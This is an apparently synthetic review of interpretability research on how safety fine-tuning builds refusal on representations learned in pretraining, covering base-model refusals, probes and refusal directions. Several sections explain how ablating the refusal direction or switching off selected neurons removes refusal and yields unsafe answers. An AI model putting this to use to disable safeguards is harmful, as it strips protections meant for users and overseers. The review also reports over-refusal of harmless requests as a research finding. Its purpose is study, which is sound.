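# How safety fine-tuning builds refusal on pretrained representations

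## How a chat model is made and how its internals are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT by training such a network in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the network learns to continue all kinds of text. Post-training includes every later stage and turns the network into a system that answers questions and follows instructions. Safety fine-tuning is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, usually with an apology and a reason.

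Researchers disagree about what safety fine-tuning changes inside the network. It might teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might attach a new response to a distinction the model already learned in pretraining. The answer bears on how easily later training can undo refusal and what a more robust method would have to change.

### One request, three models

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) includes the instruction "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" in its training data. A base model, which has only been pretrained, treats this instruction as the start of a document and continues it. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models given a request tend to repeat the question, add further questions, give some background on the topic, or produce an incoherent answer.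 Some base models even refuse, as the LessWrong post *Base LLMs Refuse Too* reports.

Training a model to follow instructions can also make it follow malicious ones. Bianchi and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on 20,000 general-purpose instructions with no added safety examples. They then gave it 50 malicious instructions and judged 44 of its responses unsafe.

For the safety-tuned versions, they mixed in pairs like the house-breaking request and its reply, in which the assistant apologises, declines to give information that goes against the law, and offers help with something legal. Adding between 500 and 1,000 such pairs made responses substantially less harmful without changing scores on standard benchmarks. With 2,000 pairs, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that only sounded dangerous, such as one about killing weeds. Evidently, a small set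 of refusals can teach a model to apologise in response to alarming words as well as harmful requests.

### The training stages

Pretraining minimises the average of −log p(next token) over a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained its open model family Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" that deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). Modern base models have therefore often been trained on text that resembles an assistant's work, which complicates any claim that their abilities arose from ordinary text alone.

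Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same loss to written demonstrations. For a prompt x and a response y, training lowers −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), where π is the model's probability for each response token given everything before it.

Preference training uses comparisons instead: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that predicts these labels. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher, and subtract a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The penalty is usually a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model and minimises

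−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one, π₀ the starting model, σ the logistic function and β a constant that sets how tightly the starting model holds the new one. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of y⁺ by a larger factor than that of y⁻. A demonstration only gives the model something to imitate, whereas a preference pair also gives it something to move away from.

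Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the released stages of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers was 39.0% for the base model, 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, and 3.9% for the final Instruct model, after DPO and reinforcement learning. Nearly all of the measured change in this pipeline therefore came with supervised fine-tuning. The base figure needs some care because an answer counted as unsafe only if it gave substantive help, so off-topic answers from the base model counted as safe.

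Fine-tuning does not have to change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each chosen weight matrix W and trains an addition to it, giving W + sBA, where s is a fixed scale, B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The product BA has the same shape as W but a rank of at most r, the width of B. Bianchi and colleagues produced the refusals described above with r set to 4, adapting only two matrices in each attention module. In LLaMA 7B, each of these matrices is 4,096 by 4,096 and there are 32 layers, so they trained about 2.1 million parameters, or roughly 0.03% of the model.

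### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Results of this kind suggested that post-training does rather little. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this idea the superficial alignment hypothesis and gave it its usual wording: a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, without any preference training, and people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious. The model still responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit. The test was small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a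 model must learn about harm from its safety data.

For more direct evidence, Lin and colleagues had Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 prompts. They then fed each answer to its base model one token at a time and recorded how highly the base model ranked each next token the chat model had chosen. That token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The disagreements clustered early in the answer and were largely over words of style and caution, such as "However", "sorry" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues also got base models to behave much like assistants without further training by using a prompt with three example exchanges, a method they called URIAL.

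The percentages are easy to over-interpret because the base model received the chat model's own answer up to each position. Once a text has begun with an apology, most language models will continue it. Two models can therefore agree on nine tokens in ten and still differ on whether to help, if they disagree on the token that begins the refusal.

Critics have also questioned the hypothesis's wording. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that LIMA and its successors mostly tested chat-style tasks, where a model can succeed largely by changing its style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) traces much of the dispute to undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities", and offers a definition from algorithmic information theory. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to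 isolate the superficial part of alignment and add only that to a base model. This part accounted for a large share of the gains from alignment, especially in safety and detoxification, but not all of them.

All of this concerns what models write. If the hypothesis holds for refusal, a model's internals should already contain the information that separates harmful from harmless requests before safety training, and safety training should leave that information largely unchanged.

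To test that, we have to separate three questions that a refusal rate combines. Does the model recognise harm, meaning that its internal state differs systematically between harmful and harmless requests? Can it refuse, meaning that some prompt or intervention will produce a refusal? And does recognition trigger refusal, so that the model refuses harmful requests but not harmless ones? Bianchi and colleagues found a case where the answers seem to differ. Their model trained without safety data readily wrote hateful arguments when instructed to. When they rephrased the same statements as opinion questions, it gave safe answers and often disagreed, so it was able to disagree but did not do so when given the instructions.

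### Inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at position i:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention module brings in information from earlier positions, while the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on one position at a time. Each module adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and after the last layer a final matrix converts this sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Because modules only add to the stream, researchers can inspect each one's contribution separately. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) apply the final conversion just before and just after a module's addition, and compare the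 scores of words typical of refusals with those of words typical of compliance. A module's refusal writing is how far its addition shifts the scores towards refusal.

A chat model receives the user's request inside a chat template, which marks where the user's turn begins and ends and where the assistant's turn begins. The last token of the template matters most for studying refusal, because attention at that position can draw on the whole request and the vector there determines the first token of the answer.

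Researchers test whether activations carry information about harm by fitting a linear probe, a classifier of the form σ(w·u + b), where u is the activation vector and w and b are learned from labelled prompts. They usually report the probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUROC shows that a linear classifier can read harm from the activations, but not that the model uses that information.

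A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that, unlike a probe, can be trained without specifying a concept to look for. It learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few items from a long dictionary. Its encoder maps the vector x to a much longer list z in which almost every entry is zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from z. Each entry of z is called a latent and has its own direction in the residual stream. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) identifies refusal latents by measuring how much more often each latent is active on harmful prompts that the model refuses than on benign prompts that it answers. A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models at once.

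### The refusal direction

The modern study of refusal inside models largely starts from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a chat model, averaged the residual stream over each group, and subtracted:

r = mean(x over harmful prompts) − mean(x over harmless prompts)

The direction r is the average displacement of the harmful prompts from the harmless mean. The calculation gives one candidate for each combination of layer and template position after the request. The researchers kept the candidate whose removal best suppressed refusal on held-out prompts, provided that adding it induced refusal and removing it barely altered the model's predictions on harmless prompts. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only block particular words, such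 as the "I" of "I cannot". For nine of the 13 models, the chosen candidate came from the last token of the template.

The direction r is a difference between averages, which shows only a correlation, so two interventions tested whether r causes refusal. Removal replaces every activation x, at all layers and positions, with x − (r̂·x)r̂, where r̂ is r scaled to length one. This deletes the part of x along r and leaves the rest unchanged. If refusal depends on r, it should disappear. Addition replaces x with x + r at a single layer while the model reads a harmless request. If r is enough to produce refusal, the model should decline the request.

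Both predictions held in all 13 chat models, which came from five families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction lowered refusal rates and led to unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B, a Google model, refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed scores on knowledge and mathematics tests, so it had not simply damaged the models. However, it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes.

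The effect was weaker in some conditions. With the direction removed, Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of a different set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt. This suggests that refusal in this model can depend on something besides r. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later identified cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions, and Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal.

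Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the refusal direction r may represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, and their method could not distinguish between these possibilities. Chat models refuse nearly all the harmful prompts and answer nearly all the harmless ones, so the difference between the average activations on the two sets combines the model's representation of harm with its preparation to refuse. Separating them requires harmful prompts that the model answers, harmless prompts that it refuses, or a model that has had no safety training.

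## Recognition of harmful requests before safety training

If the refusal direction exists in a base model, safety fine-tuning cannot have created it. In an appendix to their study, Arditi and colleagues took the direction r from four chat models and looked for it in the corresponding base models, such as Llama-3 8B. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through both versions of each model and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at a newline added after the instruction. They then compared each activation x with r by cosine similarity:

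cos(x, r) = (x·r) / (|x| |r|)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In both the base and chat models, it was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues showed this pattern as curves across the layers but did not quantify the match. They concluded that safety fine-tuning repurposes a representation the base model already has.

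Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, came close to the opposite conclusion for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The study compared the chat model's refusal direction with a direction computed from the same contrast between prompts in the base model. Their cosine similarity was only 0.155, but two unrelated directions in this space would have a similarity of about 0.012, so the base model does contain a weak precursor. The similarity did not grow over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, staying between 0.139 and 0.155. Reblitz-Richardson therefore describes the refusal direction as largely a product of post-training.

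Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Let d be the displacement between the average harmful and the average harmless activation in the base model. The gap between the two averages along r is then

r̂·d = |d| cos(d, r)

This gap is about 15% of the length of d, since the cosine is 0.155. A gap of this size can still separate the two groups if other factors cause little variation along r. Harmful and harmless requests can therefore produce different activations along the chat model's refusal direction in a base model, as Arditi and colleagues found, even when the main difference between them lies along another direction. One explanation is that the base model has the representation of harm that contributes to r but mostly lacks the preparation to refuse.

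### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to separate harmfulness from refusal in chat models. They had noticed that a chat model refuses far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens that normally follow the request are missing, which suggests that refusal forms at least partly at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the template.

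At the end of the request and again at the end of the template, Zhao and colleagues computed one cluster from harmful requests that the model refused and another from harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it accepted and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the request, the mistakes lay closer to the cluster that matched their harmfulness, but at the end of the template they lay closer to the one that matched the model's response. The model could thus represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

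The difference between the clusters of activations for harmful and harmless requests, taken at the end of the request, gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction to the activations made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone were not evidence that the two directions had different roles.

To separate recognising harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which the two require opposite answers. They told the model what a user wanted to do, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" or "No". When the user wanted to make a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, subtracting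 the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

Adding the refusal direction in the bomb example also produced "No". If the direction promotes "No" whatever the request, it would leave the cake answer unchanged even if it altered the model's judgement. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting words that express refusal.

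Later evidence is stronger for the separation than for the causal role of the harmfulness direction. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly low cosine, 0.16, in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. In a version of the reply task, adding the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of answers from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Llama result disappeared in a stricter test that used interventions of matched size and compared them with random directions.

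All these experiments used chat models. The results still indicate that the end of the request is the place to look for recognition of harm in a base model, which processes the request but normally receives no chat template.

### What a probe may be reading

Most evidence from base models comes from linear probes, which can separate harmful requests from harmless ones without detecting harm. Arditi and colleagues, for example, took their harmful instructions from collections written to test safety and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Such sets differ in topic, vocabulary, length and style, and a probe can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

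Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this possibility on four base models: Llama-3.1-8B and the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5. The training data came from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests use the same alarming words, such as "kill" in questions about how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. Tsatsos tested the probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data, and compared it with a classifier given only the text.

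To find out whether the probes worked on data from another source, Tsatsos then applied them to OR-Bench. This benchmark contains toxic requests and benign requests that sound harmful. A further test replaced the benign OR-Bench requests with ordinary Alpaca instructions. The AUROC depended heavily on which harmless prompts the probe had to tell apart from the harmful ones:

| Harmless prompts in the test | Probes | Best text-only classifier |
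|---|---|---|
| XSTest prompts with the same alarming words | 0.878–0.931 | 0.728 |
| OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful | 0.669–0.840 | 0.640 |
| Ordinary Alpaca instructions | 0.944–0.998 | not given |

The XSTest result is good evidence that base models represent more than alarming words. Length doesn't explain the result either, since a classifier using only length scored 0.508. But the probes' advantage over the text baseline shrank on OR-Bench, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was only 0.03, with overlapping confidence intervals. The probes also respond partly to how harmful a request sounds. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, but also 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful.

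The near-perfect scores against Alpaca show how much an easy comparison can inflate a probe's scores. The appendix by Arditi and colleagues therefore establishes less than it otherwise would, since its harmless instructions also came from Alpaca.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) also reports that base models separate harmful from benign prompts, with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944 across three models. A classifier that used only word counts reached 0.834 to 0.846 on the same prompts, so vocabulary accounts for much of the separation. The safety-trained versions of the models scored 0.946 to 0.976, only slightly higher than the base models.

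Even after safety training, probes can still confuse harmful requests with harmless ones that look harmful. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested probes on chat models. The probes almost perfectly separated 202 pairs of harmful and harmless requests with identical word counts, which rules out length as the explanation. On requests from unseen sources, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.93 when the harmless requests were written to look harmful.

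Another risk is that the classifier memorises its labels. Tsatsos used activations with between 3,584 and 5,120 dimensions, which is enough for a linear classifier to fit almost any labelling of 450 prompts, including a random one. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the labels and training again, which should lower the score on new prompts to about 0.5. Tsatsos instead tested the classifier on unseen types of prompt, which gives much of the same protection because a memorised labelling would not carry over to them.

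Tsatsos also applied each base model's probe, without retraining, to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The probe's AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.006 and +0.027, so whatever it detects in the base model remains in nearly the same form after instruction tuning. Arditi and colleagues ran the reverse test, carrying a direction from the chat model to the base model, but with weaker controls for vocabulary.

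The probing results establish that the information is available before safety training, but none of these controls shows that a base model uses it. Showing that would take an intervention. Tsatsos ran none, and Zhao and colleagues ran theirs on chat models. Base models plausibly do use the information, since the text that follows a threat usually differs from the text that follows a recipe, and a model that can tell the two apart will better predict what follows each.

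### When the distinction appears

Some developers release checkpoints saved during pretraining, so researchers can track how the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts forms. In *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025) built a detector that measures how close a prompt's activations are to the average activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones, and combines the results from several layers. They trained it on one dataset of prompts and tested it on eight. They evaluated it with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags.

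On checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, the detector scored 50 after 1 billion tokens of pretraining, 70 after 26 billion, 77 after 210 billion and 80 at the end, after about 5 trillion. About two thirds of this improvement came in the first 0.5% of pretraining.

Post-training then raised the score by 10 points, to 90 in the instruction-tuned model, while the last 4.8 trillion tokens of pretraining had added only 3. This gain is harder to reconcile with the idea that post-training leaves recognition unchanged. However, a chat model's activations can also encode that it is about to refuse, and a detector trained to find harmful prompts can use that signal too. The gain may therefore overstate how much better the chat model recognises harm.

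A study of moral language with stricter vocabulary controls found a similarly early start. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model through 37 checkpoints covering its first 76 billion tokens. Probes that had to separate sentences differing in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" and "greeted", reached 76% accuracy at step 1,000, the first checkpoint after training began.

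Other sentence pairs required the model to combine words. In one, a girl lies to her parents either to protect her brother or to humiliate him. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on three kinds of construction and tested them on a fourth that shared almost none of the distinguishing words. Accuracy rose from 55%, close to chance, to about 82% by step 9,000, or roughly 19 billion tokens. A classifier based on word counts reached only about 60% on the same test. The model's activations separated loaded words first and moral meaning in context soon afterwards.

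*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all seven base models it covers separate five kinds of moral content from ordinary social norms, although the separation was sometimes slight. It concludes that post-training reorganizes this structure but does not introduce it. However, moral content is only a proxy for the harmfulness of a request. In GPT-OSS-20B, most of the harmfulness direction lay outside the moral directions that Reblitz-Richardson had identified.

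How well a model separates harmful from harmless text also depends on its pretraining data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) compares two models of about 1 billion parameters, one trained only on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and the other on data that included 25% text from the forum 4chan. Probes for toxicity were more accurate on the model trained partly on 4chan. Removing all toxic text from pretraining could therefore weaken the distinction that safety fine-tuning later relies on.

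## Refusals and refusal directions in base models

In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found that all three base models they tested refused some harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues had assumed otherwise when they looked for the refusal direction in base models, writing that "base models do not refuse harmful requests". Under that assumption, models learn to recognize harm during pretraining but learn to refuse only during fine-tuning.

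### How often base models refuse

Kissane and colleagues compared three base models, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B, with a chat model built on each. For LLaMA, the chat model was Vicuna 7B. They gave all six models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public safety benchmark, and used greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

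A base model may just continue the text of a request unless the prompt marks it as part of a conversation. The chat model's template worked for the Qwen base model. The Gemma base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense when given Google's template, so the researchers changed the labels slightly and called the second speaker "assistant" instead of "model". For LLaMA, they used plain labels for the user and the assistant and left out Vicuna's usual system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite AI assistant, because that description might have produced the base model's behaviour.

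On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so a general tendency to apologize whatever the request does not explain the base models' refusals.

The 48% is still a rough figure. Matching phrases misses refusals in unusual wording, and it counts "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as a refusal. Kissane and colleagues also warn that small edits to the prompt can change a base model's output a lot. Later measurements vary accordingly, and although many base models refuse some harmful requests, there is no typical rate. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) found that the Llama 3.1 8B base model refused 21% of harmful instructions from AdvBench, another public collection. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang et al., 2026) measured refusal rates of 55% for the slightly older Llama 3 8B and 61%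 for Qwen 2.5 7B on the HarmBench benchmark. On requests from the BeaverTails dataset, the rates were 48% and 35% respectively. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that an OLMo base model showed little refusal and had no direction whose removal made much difference.

Yu and colleagues also looked for the neurons responsible for refusal. They froze the weights and trained a mask to select neurons in the MLP modules. The mask was trained so that the model would refuse when only the selected MLP neurons were active, and comply with harmful requests when only those neurons were switched off. A penalty kept the selection small, at less than 1% of the neurons. When the researchers switched these neurons off, refusals on HarmBench fell from 55% to zero in Llama 3 8B and from 61% to 0.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the rates to 38%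 and 23%, respectively.

The Llama result is fairly good evidence that particular neurons support refusal in a base model. The Qwen result is weaker, since random damage also removed most of the refusals. In both cases, the search rewarded the network for complying once the selected neurons were gone, so it may have partly created the compliance it then measured. Separate searches on one model found sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%, so none of them can be the only location of refusal. The third model in the study, Mistral 7B, was the instruction-tuned version, so its result isn't evidence about base models.

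### Adding and removing the direction

Kissane and colleagues investigated whether base and chat models refuse through the same internal mechanism. Using 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they computed one refusal direction from the base model's activations and another from the chat model's, then tested both on the base model.

The researchers multiplied each direction by a tunable coefficient and added it at every token position, at the layer it came from. The base models then refused more than 88% of the harmful requests and began to refuse harmless ones as well. It made little difference which model the direction came from, though the answers were almost always worded slightly differently.

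Removing the direction had different effects in the three families. In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, deleting it at all layers nearly ended the base model's refusals, again with either version of the direction. Kissane and colleagues concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

LLaMA 1 7B did not fit this account. It refused about half of the harmful requests, but removing the refusal direction barely changed that rate. In Vicuna, the chat model built on it, removing Vicuna's own direction suppressed refusals, but removing LLaMA's did not. LLaMA's refusals were short and blunt, while Vicuna's came with long moral explanations. When the researchers added the direction from LLaMA's activations, the model often responded that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out, which they called "incompetent refusals".

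So adding the direction was enough to make LLaMA refuse, but its ordinary refusals did not depend on it. This would be expected if the model can arrive at a refusal in several ways and only one of them involves the direction. Kissane and colleagues suggest that incompetent refusals may need a separate direction, computed from different prompts. They also note that LLaMA 1 is a less capable model that sometimes repeats the instruction, so its results may be messy for reasons unrelated to refusal.

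LLaMA's refusals seem to be a response to something about the harmful requests, not only the result of confusion. It refused roughly half of the harmful requests. If three models refused 3% of harmless requests on average, LLaMA can have refused at most about 10% of them.

### Where the refusals come from

The most obvious possible source of these refusals is ChatGPT. Its answers, including refusals, spread across the web after its release in November 2022, and a model pretrained on later web pages could have learned to imitate them. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 both came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals sound like a chat model's.

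Kissane and colleagues included LLaMA 1 to test this explanation. According to *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's description of the model, two thirds of the training data came from web scrapes made between 2017 and 2020, and the Wikipedia text dates from the summer of 2022. LLaMA 1's refusals therefore almost certainly have another source.

Readers of the post raised a different suspicion, that companies had given these "base" models undisclosed safety training before release. One reader proposed testing Pythia, an open model family whose training data is public. The researchers did this and found that Pythia 12B refused 13% of harmful requests, though it often produced nonsense. Pythia's training corpus, the Pile, predates ChatGPT. *Dated Data* (2024) reports that it contains web pages collected between 2013 and 2020 and a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia.

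Other readers pointed to the data developers now use in pretraining. Alibaba wrote in its Qwen2 technical report that it had used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining data and had mixed in instruction data, "similar to previous Qwen models". Qwen 1.5 may well have been trained the same way, which would explain why its base version handled a chat template so easily. Kissane and colleagues accepted the point and listed it as a limitation.

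Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to reduce unsafe text. Filtering could produce refusals indirectly, because removing documents in which somebody answers a harmful request would make refusals a larger share of the remaining responses to such requests. A reader suggested this explanation and withdrew the comment after thinking about LLaMA 1, but still considered filtering a plausible contributor in newer models.

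The last explanation needs no special data. A base model predicts what comes next in a text, and a refusal is a reasonable prediction when the text presents someone as an assistant and a user asks them for help with a crime. One reader remarked that a base model would probably predict fewer refusals from a "henchman". Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers, guessed that much of the effect arises because sentences like "Sorry, I can't help with that. I don't know how to" are common online. This would explain the incompetent refusals in particular, since people on forums say they don't know how to do something far more often than they cite a usage policy.

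Another result from Pythia fits this explanation. Adding Vicuna's system prompt raised its refusal rate from 13% to 100%, even though the prompt describes an AI assistant that gives helpful, detailed and polite answers and doesn't mention harm or refusing. But many of the new refusals were incompetent, and the researchers gave no refusal rate for harmless requests under the same prompt. The prompt may therefore have made Pythia more likely to refuse harmful requests in particular, or to apologise in response to any request.

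Refusals by LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that a base model can learn to refuse without any text from ChatGPT. They don't show how much of the refusal in newer base models comes from ChatGPT text, synthetic instructions or filtering, which could easily matter more in those models than ordinary web text does. They also don't explain why removing the refusal direction worked in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 but not in LLaMA 1. Exposure to chat transcripts might have concentrated refusal in a single direction, but the newer models also differ from LLaMA 1 in training methods, and three models are too few to separate these causes.

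Controlled pretraining can show that the data makes a difference. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares base models pretrained with and without safety reflections added to the text. Adding them lowered the attack success rate from 9.9% to 2.9%, and a variant of the method lowered it to 1.0%. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful web pages as dialogues in which an assistant refuses and explains why. A model trained on such dialogues has been deliberately taught to refuse, even if it is called a "base model", so for recent models the label alone is weak evidence that refusal arose without such teaching.

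### Carrying directions from base models to chat models

Kissane and colleagues mostly applied refusal directions from chat models to base models, while Du and colleagues studied the reverse. If safety fine-tuning only strengthens an existing mechanism, a direction found in the base model should still control refusal afterwards.

Their main comparison used three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, Meta's Instruct model, and a version trained with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), using the open Tülu 3 data. They used Arditi and colleagues' method to compute a refusal direction in each model, then tested it on 100 new harmful and 100 new harmless prompts. They also ran the base-to-chat test on Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B. The table shows the share of answers that began with a refusal phrase. If a direction works, removing it should lower this share and adding it should raise it.

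| Model tested | Intervention | None | Own direction | SFT direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | Remove, harmful prompts | 21% | 17% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 base | Add, harmless prompts | 1% | 59% | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 SFT | Remove, harmful prompts | 99% | 79% | – | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 SFT | Add, harmless prompts | 1% | 100% | – | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Remove, harmful prompts | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |
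| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Add, harmless prompts | 0% | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | Remove, harmful prompts | 85% | 4% | – | 13% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | Add, harmless prompts | 3% | 68% | – | 27% |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | Remove, harmful prompts | 98% | 0% | – | 87% |
| Gemma 2 Instruct | Add, harmless prompts | 2% | 75% | – | 9% |

The base model's refusal direction had almost no effect in the Instruct model. Its cosine similarity with the directions from both fine-tuned models was also very low. Du and colleagues concluded that post-training changes the refusal direction and that the base version is of limited use afterwards.

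Du and colleagues report that the base model's refusal direction fails to transfer to the chat model in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The figures support this for Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, however, removing the base direction cut refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as much as removing the chat model's own direction. That looks like a successful transfer, and it agrees with what Kissane and colleagues found in the Qwen base model.

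Removing the Llama base direction from the base model itself lowered refusals only from 21% to 17%, so it was unlikely to stop refusals in the Instruct model. The Gemma result is more informative because Kissane and colleagues had nearly ended the base model's refusals by removing a direction computed from its own activations. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, removing the base direction still left the Gemma chat model refusing 87% of harmful prompts. Chat training seems to have given Gemma a way to refuse that the base direction does not capture.

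Some of the difference may come from the experimental set-up. For Llama, the chosen token was the fourth from the end in the base model, the second from the end in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model, and the base model had a different template. Activations at different tokens of different templates can differ for reasons unrelated to safety. Du and colleagues found that a direction separating true statements from false ones stayed nearly the same through post-training and transferred well. But they computed it from plain statements that were identical for every model, so the difference between the truth and refusal results partly reflects the different kinds of input. For Qwen and Gemma, the chosen token was the last one in both versions, so the poor transfer in Gemma is harder to attribute to the set-up.

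The transfer from the SFT model to the Instruct model is, if anything, more surprising, because the two were trained separately from the same base model. Meta did not build its Instruct model from the Tülu 3 SFT model, although Du and colleagues describe the SFT model as an intermediate stage. Removing the SFT direction cut the Instruct model's refusals from 98% to 36%, and adding it made that model refuse 98% of harmless prompts. Two separate rounds of post-training produced related directions, which suggests that something in the base model shaped both, even though it is not apparent from the base model's own refusal direction.

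### Why transfer works better in one direction

Refusal directions transfer better from chat to base models than from base to chat. A likely reason is that a refusal direction contains a model's preparation to refuse only to the extent that the model refuses the harmful prompts. The cosine similarity between the two directions cannot explain the difference, because it does not depend on their order.

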